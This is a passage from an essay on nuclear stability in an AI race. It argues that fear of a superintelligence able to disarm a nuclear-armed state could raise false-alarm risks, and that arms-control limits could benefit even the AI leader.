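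To respond in these ways, a government would only have to believe that superintelligence might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed state. The danger from false alarms and nervous commanders would begin years before anyone knew whether that belief was right.

An agreement could limit radar satellites, interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for weapons research. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to launch one. Pimpale thinks a state with a large lead in AI would have no reason to accept such limits, because only its rival would benefit. But the leader would benefit too if the limits persuaded its rival not to launch on warning, since a mistaken launch would target the leader's own cities.
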